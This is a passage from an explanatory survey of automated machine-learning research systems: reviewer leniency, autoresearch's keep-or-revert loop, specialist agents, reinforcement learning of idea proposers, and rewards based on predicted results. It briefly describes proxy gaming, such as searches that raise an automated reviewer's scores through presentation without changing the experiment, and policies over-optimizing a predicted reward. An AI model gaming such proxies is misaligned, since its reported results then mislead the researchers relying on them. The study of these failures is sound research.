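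if the conference's decision counts as the truth. For the automated reviewer this is 0.83/0.52, or about 1.6, and for the human committees it is 0.48/0.17, or about 2.8. The two sets of papers were different, so the comparison is rough. But leniency is a serious fault in a judge that has to pick winners from a large number of candidates. A stricter threshold would let through fewer bad papers and also reject more good ones.

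In the published experiments, the team used the automated reviewer to compare versions of the system, not to guide the search. Its review scores rose with newer models and larger search trees. A search that used these scores could raise them by choosing a more appealing topic or writing a better introduction, without changing the experiment. It could also keep a useful negative result that a search by experiment metric would discard.

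### Autoresearch: keep or revert

The simplest version of the loop is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public repository released in March 2026. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluator, and the agent may not edit it. The second, `train.py`, contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains plain-English instructions that a person writes and revises.

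The agent edits `train.py`, trains for five minutes on one GPU and reads the validation bits per byte. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. This gives about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The pipeline has no paper-writing or review step, and it doesn't search a tree because each edit starts from the best version so far.

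The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each batch, but it gets through fewer batches in five minutes, and the score reflects both effects. Karpathy notes that the search tunes the model to one machine, so people with different GPUs cannot compare scores. Short runs also favour changes that help early in training, which may not be the ones that help most in a run of several hours.

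Keep-or-revert is a greedy search. It rejects a change that slightly worsens the score on its own but would have made a later change possible. It can also keep a change that scored well only by luck, and every later attempt then has to beat that lucky score.

Karpathy tested the approach on nanochat, a project for training small chat models that was already carefully tuned. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Many adjusted existing settings. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, lists the starting weights, the optimizer's settings and an attention window that had been set too conservatively. The agent also noticed that the model's attention was spread too thinly because the attention mechanism lacked a scaling factor, which an ordinary hyperparameter search would not have added.

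The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer one. nanochat records how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. According to the project's notes, *Leaderboard* (2026), the changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes came from a private version of autoresearch, so the public repository alone may not reproduce them.

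The carry-over looks real, even though CORE is noisy. In seven identical runs of the previous record, CORE ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three runs missed the target of 0.2565. With the agent's changes, five runs averaged 0.269, higher than the best of those seven, even though Karpathy had cut the training data by about 8%. CORE was also a partly independent check, because the agent had been working to lower the validation loss. METR (2026) counts the speed-up among anecdotes of autonomous contributions to AI research, and "anecdote" is a fair label for a result from one project.

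A human contributor, ddudek, set the record just before it by finding that a different training dataset worked better, which cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The public version of autoresearch could not have made that discovery, because its agent may not edit the file that sets up the data.

### Specialist agents with a shared record

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system in which several agents work at once, each on one part of the problem, such as architecture, the optimizer or data. The agents, which all used Claude Opus 4.7, wrote a hypothesis for each trial, edited the code and submitted it to an evaluator they could not change. A shared record, called the lineage, stored the hypotheses, edits, scores and causes of failure. People set up the tasks and roles but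 did not choose or repair any trials during the search.

The agents worked on three tasks:

| Task | Goal and limits | Agents | Trials | Kept | Start | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | lowest bits per byte; code and model under 16 MB; 10 minutes of training | 10 | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| NanoChat-D12 | highest CORE from a 12-layer model; 90 minutes | 5 | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
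| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | fastest training to 96% accuracy | 5 | 97 | 4 | 26.36 s | 25.15 s |

The system kept 45 of the 1,197 trials. Another 592 were valid but no better than the current best, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke one of the limits.

The 38.7% gain on NanoChat-D12 is by far the largest, and most of it came from training for longer. One agent noticed that most layers were using a slow attention routine and switched them to a faster one, which raised CORE to 0.1695. Later agents used the spare time to train on more data and reached 0.2241. But *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) reports that a normal training run for a 12-layer model takes about five minutes on eight GPUs, so the baseline probably left most of its 90 minutes unused. Using that time was sensible engineering, but the size of the gain is due more to the baseline than to the new recipe.

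The Parameter Golf gain is small, at 0.81%, but the baseline was a public record. The 36 kept changes lowered the score by an average of 0.00024 each. The system kept any valid trial that beat the previous best, without repeating it, so some of those gains may have been luck. On CIFAR-10, 81 of the 97 trials missed the accuracy limit. The winning recipe averaged 96.008% over ten runs, a margin of about eight images in 100,000, so luck could easily decide whether a recipe passes.

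Ning and colleagues write that the agents "combine and transfer known techniques" and proposed nothing as new in structure as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The agents could find existing techniques by searching the web and, on Parameter Golf, by reading a library of other people's submissions. About 13% of the trials came from architecture specialists or concerned architecture, and some of these rewrote large parts of the model, but those proposals also drew on existing ideas.

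### Parents, history and abandoned branches

The four systems fill in the loop differently:

| System | What it builds on | What the model reads | What judges an attempt | When it drops a branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 | the previous experiment | earlier ideas, notes and edits | nothing during the search | after repeated crashes or five experiments |
| The AI Scientist, tree search | the best working node, or sometimes a buggy one | the parent's code, results and errors | a language model | when another node wins the stage |
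| autoresearch | the current best | the agent's own session | bits per byte | after one run without improvement |
| Specialist agents | the current best, or an earlier saved version | the leaderboard, a summary of past ideas and the latest ten trials | the task metric, within fixed limits | never permanently |

To test how much the history matters, Ning and colleagues reran Parameter Golf for 200 trials with the same specialists but without the shared record. The agents could still see the best code and its score. With the record, the system had found 16 improvements in its first 200 trials and reached 1.0731. Without it, the system found three, the last at trial 75, and finished at 1.0774.

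They attribute much of the difference to the time limit on evaluation. The best code already ran close to that limit, and agents without the record repeatedly proposed changes that exceeded it, on 61.5% of trials compared with 19.0%. The time limit doesn't fully explain the difference, because ten agents with identical instructions and full access to the record exceeded it almost as often, on 59.0% of trials, and still found ten improvements. Dividing the work into roles seems to have helped the agents stay within the limit, while the record also helped them find improvements in other ways. With only one run of each arrangement, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

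A record of past trials also lets agents reuse ideas from failed attempts. In trial 587, an agent added a new term to the loss used to adapt the model during evaluation. The score was good, but the submission was 2,056 bytes too large. The evaluator reported both facts, and an agent kept the term in trial 596, saved the space elsewhere and set a new best score. Plain keep-or-revert would have restored the old code after trial 587, and the idea would have been lost unless the agent remembered to return to it.

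## Training a model on the results of its experiments

The search systems described so far do not change the model's weights, while reinforcement learning does. In January 2026, Si and colleagues tried both approaches on the same two problems, using the same system to run the experiments. Search found solutions far better than the baselines. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the model's ideas but did not improve the best ones.

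### Two problems and an automated executor

One problem is the 25-minute version of the nanoGPT speedrun, where the baseline reaches a loss of 3.255. The other concerns post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from large amounts of text is trained in a particular skill. Here the proposer (the model that suggests changes) has to find a better way to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, to solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. The baseline, a standard implementation of GRPO, reaches 48.0% accuracy on the validation problems. An idea's score is the highest validation accuracy at any point in a run of fixed length.

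The proposer tries to improve GRPO in the maths environment, and the researchers later used GRPO to train the proposer itself.

The proposer writes its idea in plain language, and an automated executor turns it into a score in three steps:

1. The implementer asks a coding model for ten versions of the code change. If a version does not fit the baseline's files, the coding model sees the error and can revise it up to twice. The implementer passes on the first version that fits.
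2. The scheduler picks up the new code, looks up how many GPUs the environment needs and prepares the job.
3. The worker runs the experiment and uploads the logs. If the code crashes, the worker stops, and the idea gets no second try.

An idea's score depends partly on which model writes the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented 50 of its own ideas in each environment, 84% of the maths ideas and 90% of the nanoGPT ideas ran successfully. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, the figures were 42% and 78%.

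### Ten rounds of search

The search began with a batch of new ideas, 50 for maths or 80 for nanoGPT. In each later round, the proposer wrote part of the batch as variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline. For the rest, it received a random sample of earlier ideas and had to suggest something completely different from them. Variants made up half the batch at first, and their share grew over later rounds.

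On the maths problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% in the second round. It found that a simpler training rule worked better in this setting, one that still compared each answer with its group's average but dropped GRPO's limits on the size of an update. The rest of the gain came from careful tuning. The best student in a Stanford course, working on the same problem with the same time limit, got 68.8%, so the model's lead was very small. The individual accuracies that Si and colleagues report are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a validation set of about 500 problems, so a lead of 0.6 points would be three problems.

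On nanoGPT, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a loss of 3.141 in the ninth round by combining architecture changes, new hyperparameters and an average of the model's weights over training. This recipe reached the speedrun's target in 19.7 minutes, when the human record was 2.1 minutes. Much of the difference between the two comparisons is probably because the students were doing a course assignment, while the speedrunners had well over a year of public competition.

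Only Opus kept finding better solutions as the search went on. Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early, though GPT-5 still did clearly better with the search than when it wrote the same number of ideas independently.

A language model sorted all the ideas into hyperparameter ideas, which only change settings that the baseline code already has, and algorithmic ideas, which need new code.

| Problem and model | Hyperparameter ideas | Average | Best | Algorithmic ideas | Average | Best |
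|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 95.0% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Maths, Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 69.4% | 58.9% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Maths, Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 96.3% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| nanoGPT, GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 84.6% | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| nanoGPT, Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 68.7% | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| nanoGPT, Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 91.3% | 3.419 | 3.141 |

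The proposers did much more than tune hyperparameters, and in four of the six searches the best idea was algorithmic. But the average algorithmic idea was worse than the baseline in every search, often by a lot. There were also more algorithmic ideas, which made it more likely that one of them would be the best. Opus's best algorithmic idea on nanoGPT was the best of about 730, and it beat the best of about 70 hyperparameter ideas by only 0.006.

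Some of the ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, though the proposers could not search the literature. Si and colleagues did not assess how novel the ideas were, or test the winning recipes on larger models or other data.

### A higher average and the same maximum

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B as the proposer. It received the same prompt every time, with the baseline code and a request for an improvement, but no results from earlier attempts. In each training step it wrote 256 ideas for maths or 128 for nanoGPT, and the executor ran them all. Each nanoGPT idea needed eight GPUs, so running all 128 at once took 1,024 GPUs. The reward was the validation accuracy for maths and $1/\text{loss}$ for nanoGPT, or zero if the idea failed to run.

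The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on maths after 40 steps, and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT after 68 steps. The highest reward in each group fluctuated throughout training, with no clear upward trend.

Si and colleagues also describe the nanoGPT result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Each figure is one divided by the average reward, which counts failed runs as zero, so the figures don't show how high the final losses were in the experiments that ran, or whether those losses fell.

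The ideas became much more alike. At the start, 51 of the 128 nanoGPT ideas were versions of two simple changes. One swaps RMSNorm for LayerNorm, two similar ways of rescaling the numbers inside a network. The other averages the model's weights over several points in training. By the end, 119 of the 128 were one or the other. Researchers call this narrowing of a model's outputs mode collapse. Weight averaging is a reasonable idea and was part of the search's best recipe, but Opus had combined it with many other changes.

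The proposer's reasoning also grew shorter, whereas reinforcement learning on maths problems has often made reasoning longer. In the first 20 steps, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to implement, so training for reward favoured short reasoning.

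### Why training favoured safe ideas

A calculation with the losses from the search shows how this can happen. It is only an illustration, not a measurement of the trained model. An idea that runs but changes nothing has the baseline's loss of 3.255 and earns $1/3.255 = 0.307$. The best idea from the whole search, with a loss of 3.141, earns 0.318. If the do-nothing idea runs 95% of the time, the record-setting idea matches its expected reward only if its own chance of running, $p$, satisfies

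$$p \times 0.318 \ge 0.95 \times 0.307, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \ge 0.92.$$

An idea that ran half the time would need a loss of 1.71 to compete, a little over half the lowest loss any idea reached in the search.

The average reward could also have risen because more of the ideas ran, even if the ideas were no better. If every successful run had only equalled the baseline, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean 80%. On the same assumption, the maths result would mean that the share rose from 53% to 71%.

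GRPO's comparison within each group does little to correct this. Suppose that in a group of 128 nanoGPT ideas, 26 crash, 101 match the baseline and one matches the record. The advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages each idea, are −1.98 for a crash, 0.50 for matching the baseline and 0.59 for matching the record. Training encourages the record-matching idea slightly more than any one baseline-matching idea, but the 101 baseline-matching ideas together get far more encouragement. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes recent work that attributes collapse to this kind of feedback loop, in which the outcomes a model already produces often get more total encouragement and so become even more frequent.

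Crashes explain less of the maths result. An idea as good as the best one found by search would earn 0.694, against 0.480 for the baseline, so it would need to run only 66% of the time to match the average reward of an idea that changes nothing and runs 95% of the time. The maximum still did not rise. Training cannot reinforce an idea that the model never produces, and Qwen3-30B may never have proposed one that good. Even the much larger Qwen3-235B reached only 50.2% with the best of its 50 ideas.

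The researchers tried three remedies on the maths problem:

- *Showing earlier results.* They added ideas and scores from the previous step to the prompt. This brought no significant improvement in the early steps.
- *Rewarding length.* They paid a bonus of up to 0.3 for longer outputs. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward stopped rising too. The average reward for accuracy had started at 0.253, so a long answer could earn more from its length than from a typical experiment.
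- *Penalizing repetition.* They subtracted reward for word overlap with the previous step's ideas. The overlap stayed steady and the accuracy reward rose, but not markedly faster than in the main run.

They stopped all three runs early, so these are weak grounds for ruling the remedies out.

It is also unclear whether the training method or the executor needs fixing first. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) tested language models on this question by having them pick the follow-up that the original researchers favoured. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a new learning objective, because over 90% of ideas already ran. GPT-OSS 120B matched the researchers by choosing a better executor, because complicated ideas failed more often.

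The illustration above suggests that either could help. If no ideas crashed, and one set the record while the other 127 equalled the baseline, the record's advantage would be 11.3 instead of 0.59. GRPO would magnify the small differences that remained. But it would also magnify seed noise, so one lucky run could strongly reinforce an idea that had no effect.

### Objectives that reward the best attempt

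Most reinforcement learning aims to produce a policy that people will use many times, so the policy's average performance matters. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that discovery is different because the goal is a single solution. A policy that usually fails is fine if it beats the best known result once. Researchers can discard the failed experiments, although running them still costs money.

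One way to put this into the training objective is to reward the expected maximum of several attempts, known as max@k:

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(r_1, \dots, r_k)\right]$$

An idea that sets the nanoGPT record but runs successfully only 10% of the time has an average reward of about 0.03, a tenth of the do-nothing idea's. But with 32 or more attempts at each, the record-setting idea has the higher expected maximum reward. An objective based on the average would favour the do-nothing idea regardless of the number of attempts.

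*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) shows how to train for this objective by transforming the rewards and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes the credit for an attempt as the expected amount by which it improves on the best of $k-1$ others. In the group of 128 above, a do-nothing idea earns no credit when the others include another do-nothing idea, so nearly all the credit goes to the record. The same paper warns that one earlier method of estimating credit gives every attempt a positive value, which can steer training towards poor choices.

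Yuksekgonul and colleagues use another objective, which they call entropic:

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

During training, each attempt gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is its reward. When $\beta$ is near zero, this is much like training for the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches training for the maximum alone. The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. With the nanoGPT rewards above, $\beta = 2$ would give the record only 1.02 times the weight of the baseline, while $\beta = 400$ would give it about 86 times. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no constant that worked well across tasks, so their method, TTT-Discover, adjusts $\beta$ during training to limit how far the weighting can move the model from its current behaviour.

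TTT-Discover also starts new attempts from earlier solutions. It picks a stored solution $s$ with a high value of

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

where $Q(s)$ is the best reward of any attempt that started from $s$, and $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher by reward. $T$ is the total number of expansions so far, $n(s)$ is the number that started from $s$ or its descendants, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The last factor gives rarely tried solutions a chance.

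The researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b separately on each problem, for 50 steps of 512 attempts each. Most of the problems came from mathematics, programming contests and GPU kernel design, not from machine-learning experiments. For one kernel contest, they removed parts of the method to see how much each mattered. The best human-written kernel took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
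|---|---|---|
| entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | yes | 1,203 |
| entropic, $\beta = 2$ | yes | 1,484 |
| average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| no training | yes | 2,061 |
| entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | no | 5,274 |
| average reward | no | 5,329 |
| no training | no | 5,352 |

When runs reused earlier solutions, training on the average reward was barely better than no training, while the entropic objective made a large difference. Without reuse, the objective hardly mattered. Si and colleagues' main training runs also started every attempt from the same baseline, so changing their objective alone might not have been enough. However, the comparison used single runs on one problem, and the researchers who ran it say that more tuning could have improved the weaker versions.

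TTT-Discover set new records on most of the problems its developers tried. It needs a continuous reward. It also trains a model for one problem and keeps only the best solution, so the results do not show that the model became a better researcher in general. Compute is another obstacle to using it in a research gym. A training run cost about $500 in model use, but running 25,600 nanoGPT experiments, at 25 minutes on eight GPUs each, would take about 85,000 GPU-hours. This is one reason some researchers reward predicted results instead.

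Later papers disagree about what causes the narrowing. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attributes it to training on the average, and adds a bonus for attempts whose results are uncertain. *CURIO* (2026) argues that strongly favouring the highest rewards can also narrow the search, because an approach with a low score now may need several refinements before it scores well. It adds a reward for curiosity, and on two mathematical problems its programs stayed more varied than TTT-Discover's at every stage shown.

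Others have tried to make this kind of training more efficient. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small proposer and leaves a stronger executor unchanged, the same division of work that Si and colleagues used. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) updates a memory of past results instead of the model's weights, and presents this as a more efficient alternative to training.

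### Best results in later training runs

Several projects in 2026 trained models on the scores of real machine-learning experiments, but not all measured the best result. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B to earn as much reward as possible per unit of time. On nanoGPT, its average loss ended 85.7% further below the 3.28 target than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model lost 10 points when a script failed, and the failure counted as using the full time limit. This stopped the model from gaining by crashing quickly, but it penalizes risky ideas far more than a reward of zero does. The reported scores are averages over parallel attempts, so the best attempt could have improved by more or not at all.

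*Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to propose improvements to the methods of published papers. The model first learned to imitate 1,000 examples from stronger models, then trained with a form of GRPO on 1,500 ideas whose scores were already known. For the test, GPT-5.6 Sol implemented the model's ideas for ten papers outside the training data. A score of 0 means matching the paper's method, and 100 means matching the average size of change that a group of leading models achieved. The median score was 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after GRPO.

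The typical idea improved, though two-thirds of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. The test used one idea per paper from each version of the model, so it cannot show whether the best of 100 ideas improved, or whether the ideas for a single paper became more alike.

*RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* (Naihin and Fallah, 2026), a small independent project, provides a more direct comparison. Naihin and Fallah trained Qwen3-14B on Karpathy's autoresearch task, where the baseline scored 1.056 bits per byte and lower is better. They used SDPO, a method in which a copy of the model that has seen the experiment's feedback teaches the model that has not. The model can learn this way even when every attempt in a group fails. They then gave the trained and untrained models 50 attempts each, with and without feedback on earlier attempts.

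| Model | Feedback | Average | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | no | 1.122 | 1.032 |
| trained with SDPO | no | 1.060 | 1.028 |
| untrained | yes | 1.066 | 1.038 |
| trained with SDPO | yes | 1.071 | 1.023 |

Without feedback, the average improved by 0.062 and the best result by 0.004. With feedback, the average got slightly worse and the best result improved by 0.015. A model's average evidently predicts its best result poorly, though the best of 50 also depends a lot on luck. In the same project, an untrained Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 1.009 on one of its 50 attempts, which Naihin and Fallah consider a lucky outlier.

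The GRPO run did worse. Its best score after 4,864 attempts was 1.037, worse than the 1.032 that the untrained model had reached in 50. With a tree search added, GRPO's best result beat SDPO's, which again suggests that building on earlier attempts matters at least as much as the learning method. SDPO also had a problem with repetition. By step 100, only about 10% of its proposed edits were new, even though the feedback included praise for new edits and instructions to try something else after a repeated one.

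The clearest rise in best results comes from *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trained a 35-billion-parameter model on data-science tasks, many of them from Kaggle. Its developers used entropic weighting and also rescaled the rewards for each task, setting the top and bottom of the scale close to the model's current scores. On nanoGPT, for example, a scale on which a loss of 3.30 earned 0 and 3.141 earned 1 would give the baseline 0.28. A record-setting idea that earned 1 would then need only a 27% chance of running to match the expected reward of an idea that changed nothing and had a 95% chance of running. With both changes, the best reward in each group rose more during training than under the developers' earlier reward.

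Training also improved the model's results when it worked inside a search program that kept its best solution. With the same search program and 12 hours for each of 22 Kaggle competitions, the model won a medal in 39% of them before training and 61% after. This rise combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, because the training again began with imitation, this time of 26,259 examples that included successful solutions and revisions from stronger models. The developers included this stage because earlier research had found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing good solutions more frequent, while imitation can teach it new ones.

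## Rewarding predicted results instead of measured ones

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every proposal, and in a research gym each reward can require a full training run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a language model with 486 million parameters once, on 8 billion tokens, takes about 45 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. Its example of reinforcement learning has 100 updates, each covering 32 research states (a state is a task plus the record of earlier experiments on it), with 8 proposals per state.

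$$100 \times 32 \times 8 = 25{,}600 \text{ runs}, \qquad 25{,}600 \times 45 = 1{,}152{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At about $14 per GPU-hour, this comes to over $16 million. The example is on the expensive side, since the 200 experiments that Lin and colleagues ran averaged about 14 GPU-hours each, which would bring the total nearer to $5 million.

Writing the proposals takes much less compute than running the experiments, because one GPU can generate many proposals at once. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that each experiment needs its own sandbox and machine time, so the resources required grow in proportion to the number of proposals.

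One way to save money is to shrink the experiments. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples each. This cut execution time more than 13-fold, enough to train an agent on real results. But the best method for 200 examples may not be the best for a million. The other way is to predict most of the results and run only a few experiments.

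### How well language models predict experiments

A research world model predicts an experiment's result without running it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model for this. The prompt describes the task, the baseline and the proposed change, and can include records of past experiments. The model returns one number, its prediction of the median gain if the experiment were repeated many times. Its weights never change, so it learns about a particular environment only from the records.

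Wang and colleagues tested this on 2,653 experiments from nine environments, which had taken 171,862 GPU-hours to run. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the proposals (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation). Across five environments, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.506 without records and 0.774 with records from the same environment. In a separate test on five pretraining environments, records from the other environments raised the average from 0.628 to 0.729.

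Records helped much more than extra reasoning. In one environment, based on a small OLMo 3 model, the highest reasoning effort raised the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. Records raised it to 0.892 even at the lowest effort.

The predicted sizes of the gains were less accurate than their predicted order. In the same environment, the average error was 0.020 bits per byte even with records, nearly four times the seed noise of 0.0054. Order matters more for deciding what to run, though. When Wang and colleagues tested choosing three proposals out of 16, a random choice missed the best available gain by 0.0132 on average. Opus missed it by 0.0028 without records and 0.0007 with them. Both shortfalls are smaller than the seed noise, so in this case the model's general knowledge provided most of the benefit even without records. Scoring all 16 proposals cost about $6, or 5% of the price of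 one typical experiment.

In a simulated research project with 24 experiments, starting with 244 records from the same environment raised the best gain by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other environments raised it by 11.6%. The comparison doesn't count the experiments needed to collect those records, which were ten times as many as in the project itself. Leaving them out is reasonable for a laboratory that already has the records.

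Records of experiments on other models can also mislead. A simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve a small nanochat model's score by 0.018, because similar changes had helped other models. But nanochat's baseline already used Muon, and the change made the score worse by 0.036. Opus, without any records, had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

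Several groups use predictions like these to guide a search. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and its validation score. On new programs for the same 17 tasks, the model's output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger prompted models. Its predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of programs, although a simple lookup of past scores for the task was that close for 55.2%. The search actually ran a program when the model's confidence was low or the predicted score would be a new best.

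In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a model pick the most promising candidate without predicting its score. This raised their agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

In these searches, the final choice still depends on measured scores. Lin and colleagues instead use the predictions as the reward for training.

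### LM2LM's reward

Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, trains a proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, to suggest better ways of training small language models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts the results, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra writes the code for the experiments that do run. Neither OpenAI model changes during training.

Each task specifies a family of models, a size, an amount of training data and a baseline recipe. The gain is the baseline's loss minus the new loss.

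The proposer works from a library of possible changes. For ordinary language models, the library has 40 entries, including learning-rate schedules, optimizer settings and the reach of the attention mechanism. The proposer can combine these changes freely, choose its own numbers within set ranges and invent new variants of some settings. It cannot change the model's size, the data or the evaluation.

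GPT-6 Sol predicts a gain $\hat g$ for each proposal, and LM2LM converts it to a common scale:

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\hat g}{\tau},\, -6,\, 6\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the task's seed noise or the typical spread of its predicted gains, whichever is larger. A gain of 0.003 is about four times the seed noise on one of the NanoChat tasks but about half the seed noise on one of the OLMo 3 tasks, so raw gains are not comparable across tasks. Clipping limits the effect of any one extreme prediction.

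The final reward also depends on what kind of proposal it is:

- A new, workable proposal earns $r$ plus or minus an adjustment for diversity.
- A proposal that repeats the baseline or an earlier experiment scores 1 point below the worst workable proposal in its group.
- A proposal whose changes have no effect scores −3.
- A proposal that the executor cannot implement scores −6.

The diversity adjustment favours proposals that differ from most of the group. If seven of eight proposals change the learning-rate schedule and one changes the attention mechanism, the attention proposal gains about 0.8 standard deviations of the group's predicted rewards, and the others each lose about 0.1. This can change the ranking of proposals with similar predictions, but it is too small to make up for a very poor prediction.

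LM2LM trains with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so trivial differences in reward within a group stay small.

The predictor starts with records of 100 real experiments. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, the executor runs about 30 to 40 of the proposals the predictor currently rates highest and adds their measured gains to the records. Lin and colleagues call this on-policy calibration. By step 96, LM2LM has run 200 real experiments and rewarded roughly 25,000 proposals. Based on their published costs, the predictions cost less than $900 in total, or about 3.5 cents each, while an average real experiment cost almost $200.

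### Results on held-out tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the trained proposer on ten held-out tasks that differed from the training tasks in model size, training budget or both. The tasks provided 60 research states for ordinary language models and 18 for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Each proposer made four proposals per state, and the executor ran all of them. The table shows the results for ordinary language models, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte.

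| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% |

The trained proposer did better than the model that had judged its proposals. Nearly two in five of its proposals still worsened the model it was trying to improve, a higher rate than for GPT-6 Sol with records. Imitation did not work with so little data. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on proposals from the 300 records, its average gain fell to −12.19, and training only on the successful proposals lowered it further to −22.95. LM2LM also had the highest average on the diffusion tasks, where 7.6% of its proposals were harmful.

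One family of models, Qwen3, supplied only 12 of the 60 states in the table but about 79% of LM2LM's total gain. Without Qwen3, LM2LM averaged 4.42 and the best alternative 3.09. On NanoChat, LM2LM made results slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records beat it in all 17 states. LM2LM has a smaller lead on a measure less sensitive to a few big wins, which is how often proposals beat the baseline by more than twice the seed noise. Its proposals did so 50.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for GPT-6 Sol with records.

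Lin and colleagues tested an unfamiliar model family by training a new proposer without any Qwen3 tasks or records. It averaged 53.72 on the 12 Qwen3 states, against 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families. It won in only 62.5% of those states, so some of its wins must have been very large. Qwen3 has its own architecture and tokenizer, but in these experiments it used the same training data and evaluation as OLMo 3, which stayed in the proposer's training set. The proposer therefore transferred to a new architecture at a similar small scale, but this test did not cover larger models.

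Generating LM2LM's training rewards cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 needed to collect 300 records for GPT-6 Sol. The GPU time for training the proposer brought LM2LM's total cost to $56,100, which reduced the saving to about 6%. Both figures are far below the millions of dollars that measured rewards would have cost.

### Over-optimization of a predicted reward

A predictor can be accurate on past experiments and still be a poor reward. Training makes highly rated proposals more common, including some that the predictor overrates. As the proposer gets better at earning predicted reward, more of its proposals may be overrated.

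Researchers first studied this in detail with models that predict human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" model so that they could measure the true score throughout. They trained a second model on the gold model's judgements, then optimized a policy against the second model. The true score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). That paper defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the predicted reward lowers the true one. Gao and colleagues also penalized the policy for moving away from the starting model, but this did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance.

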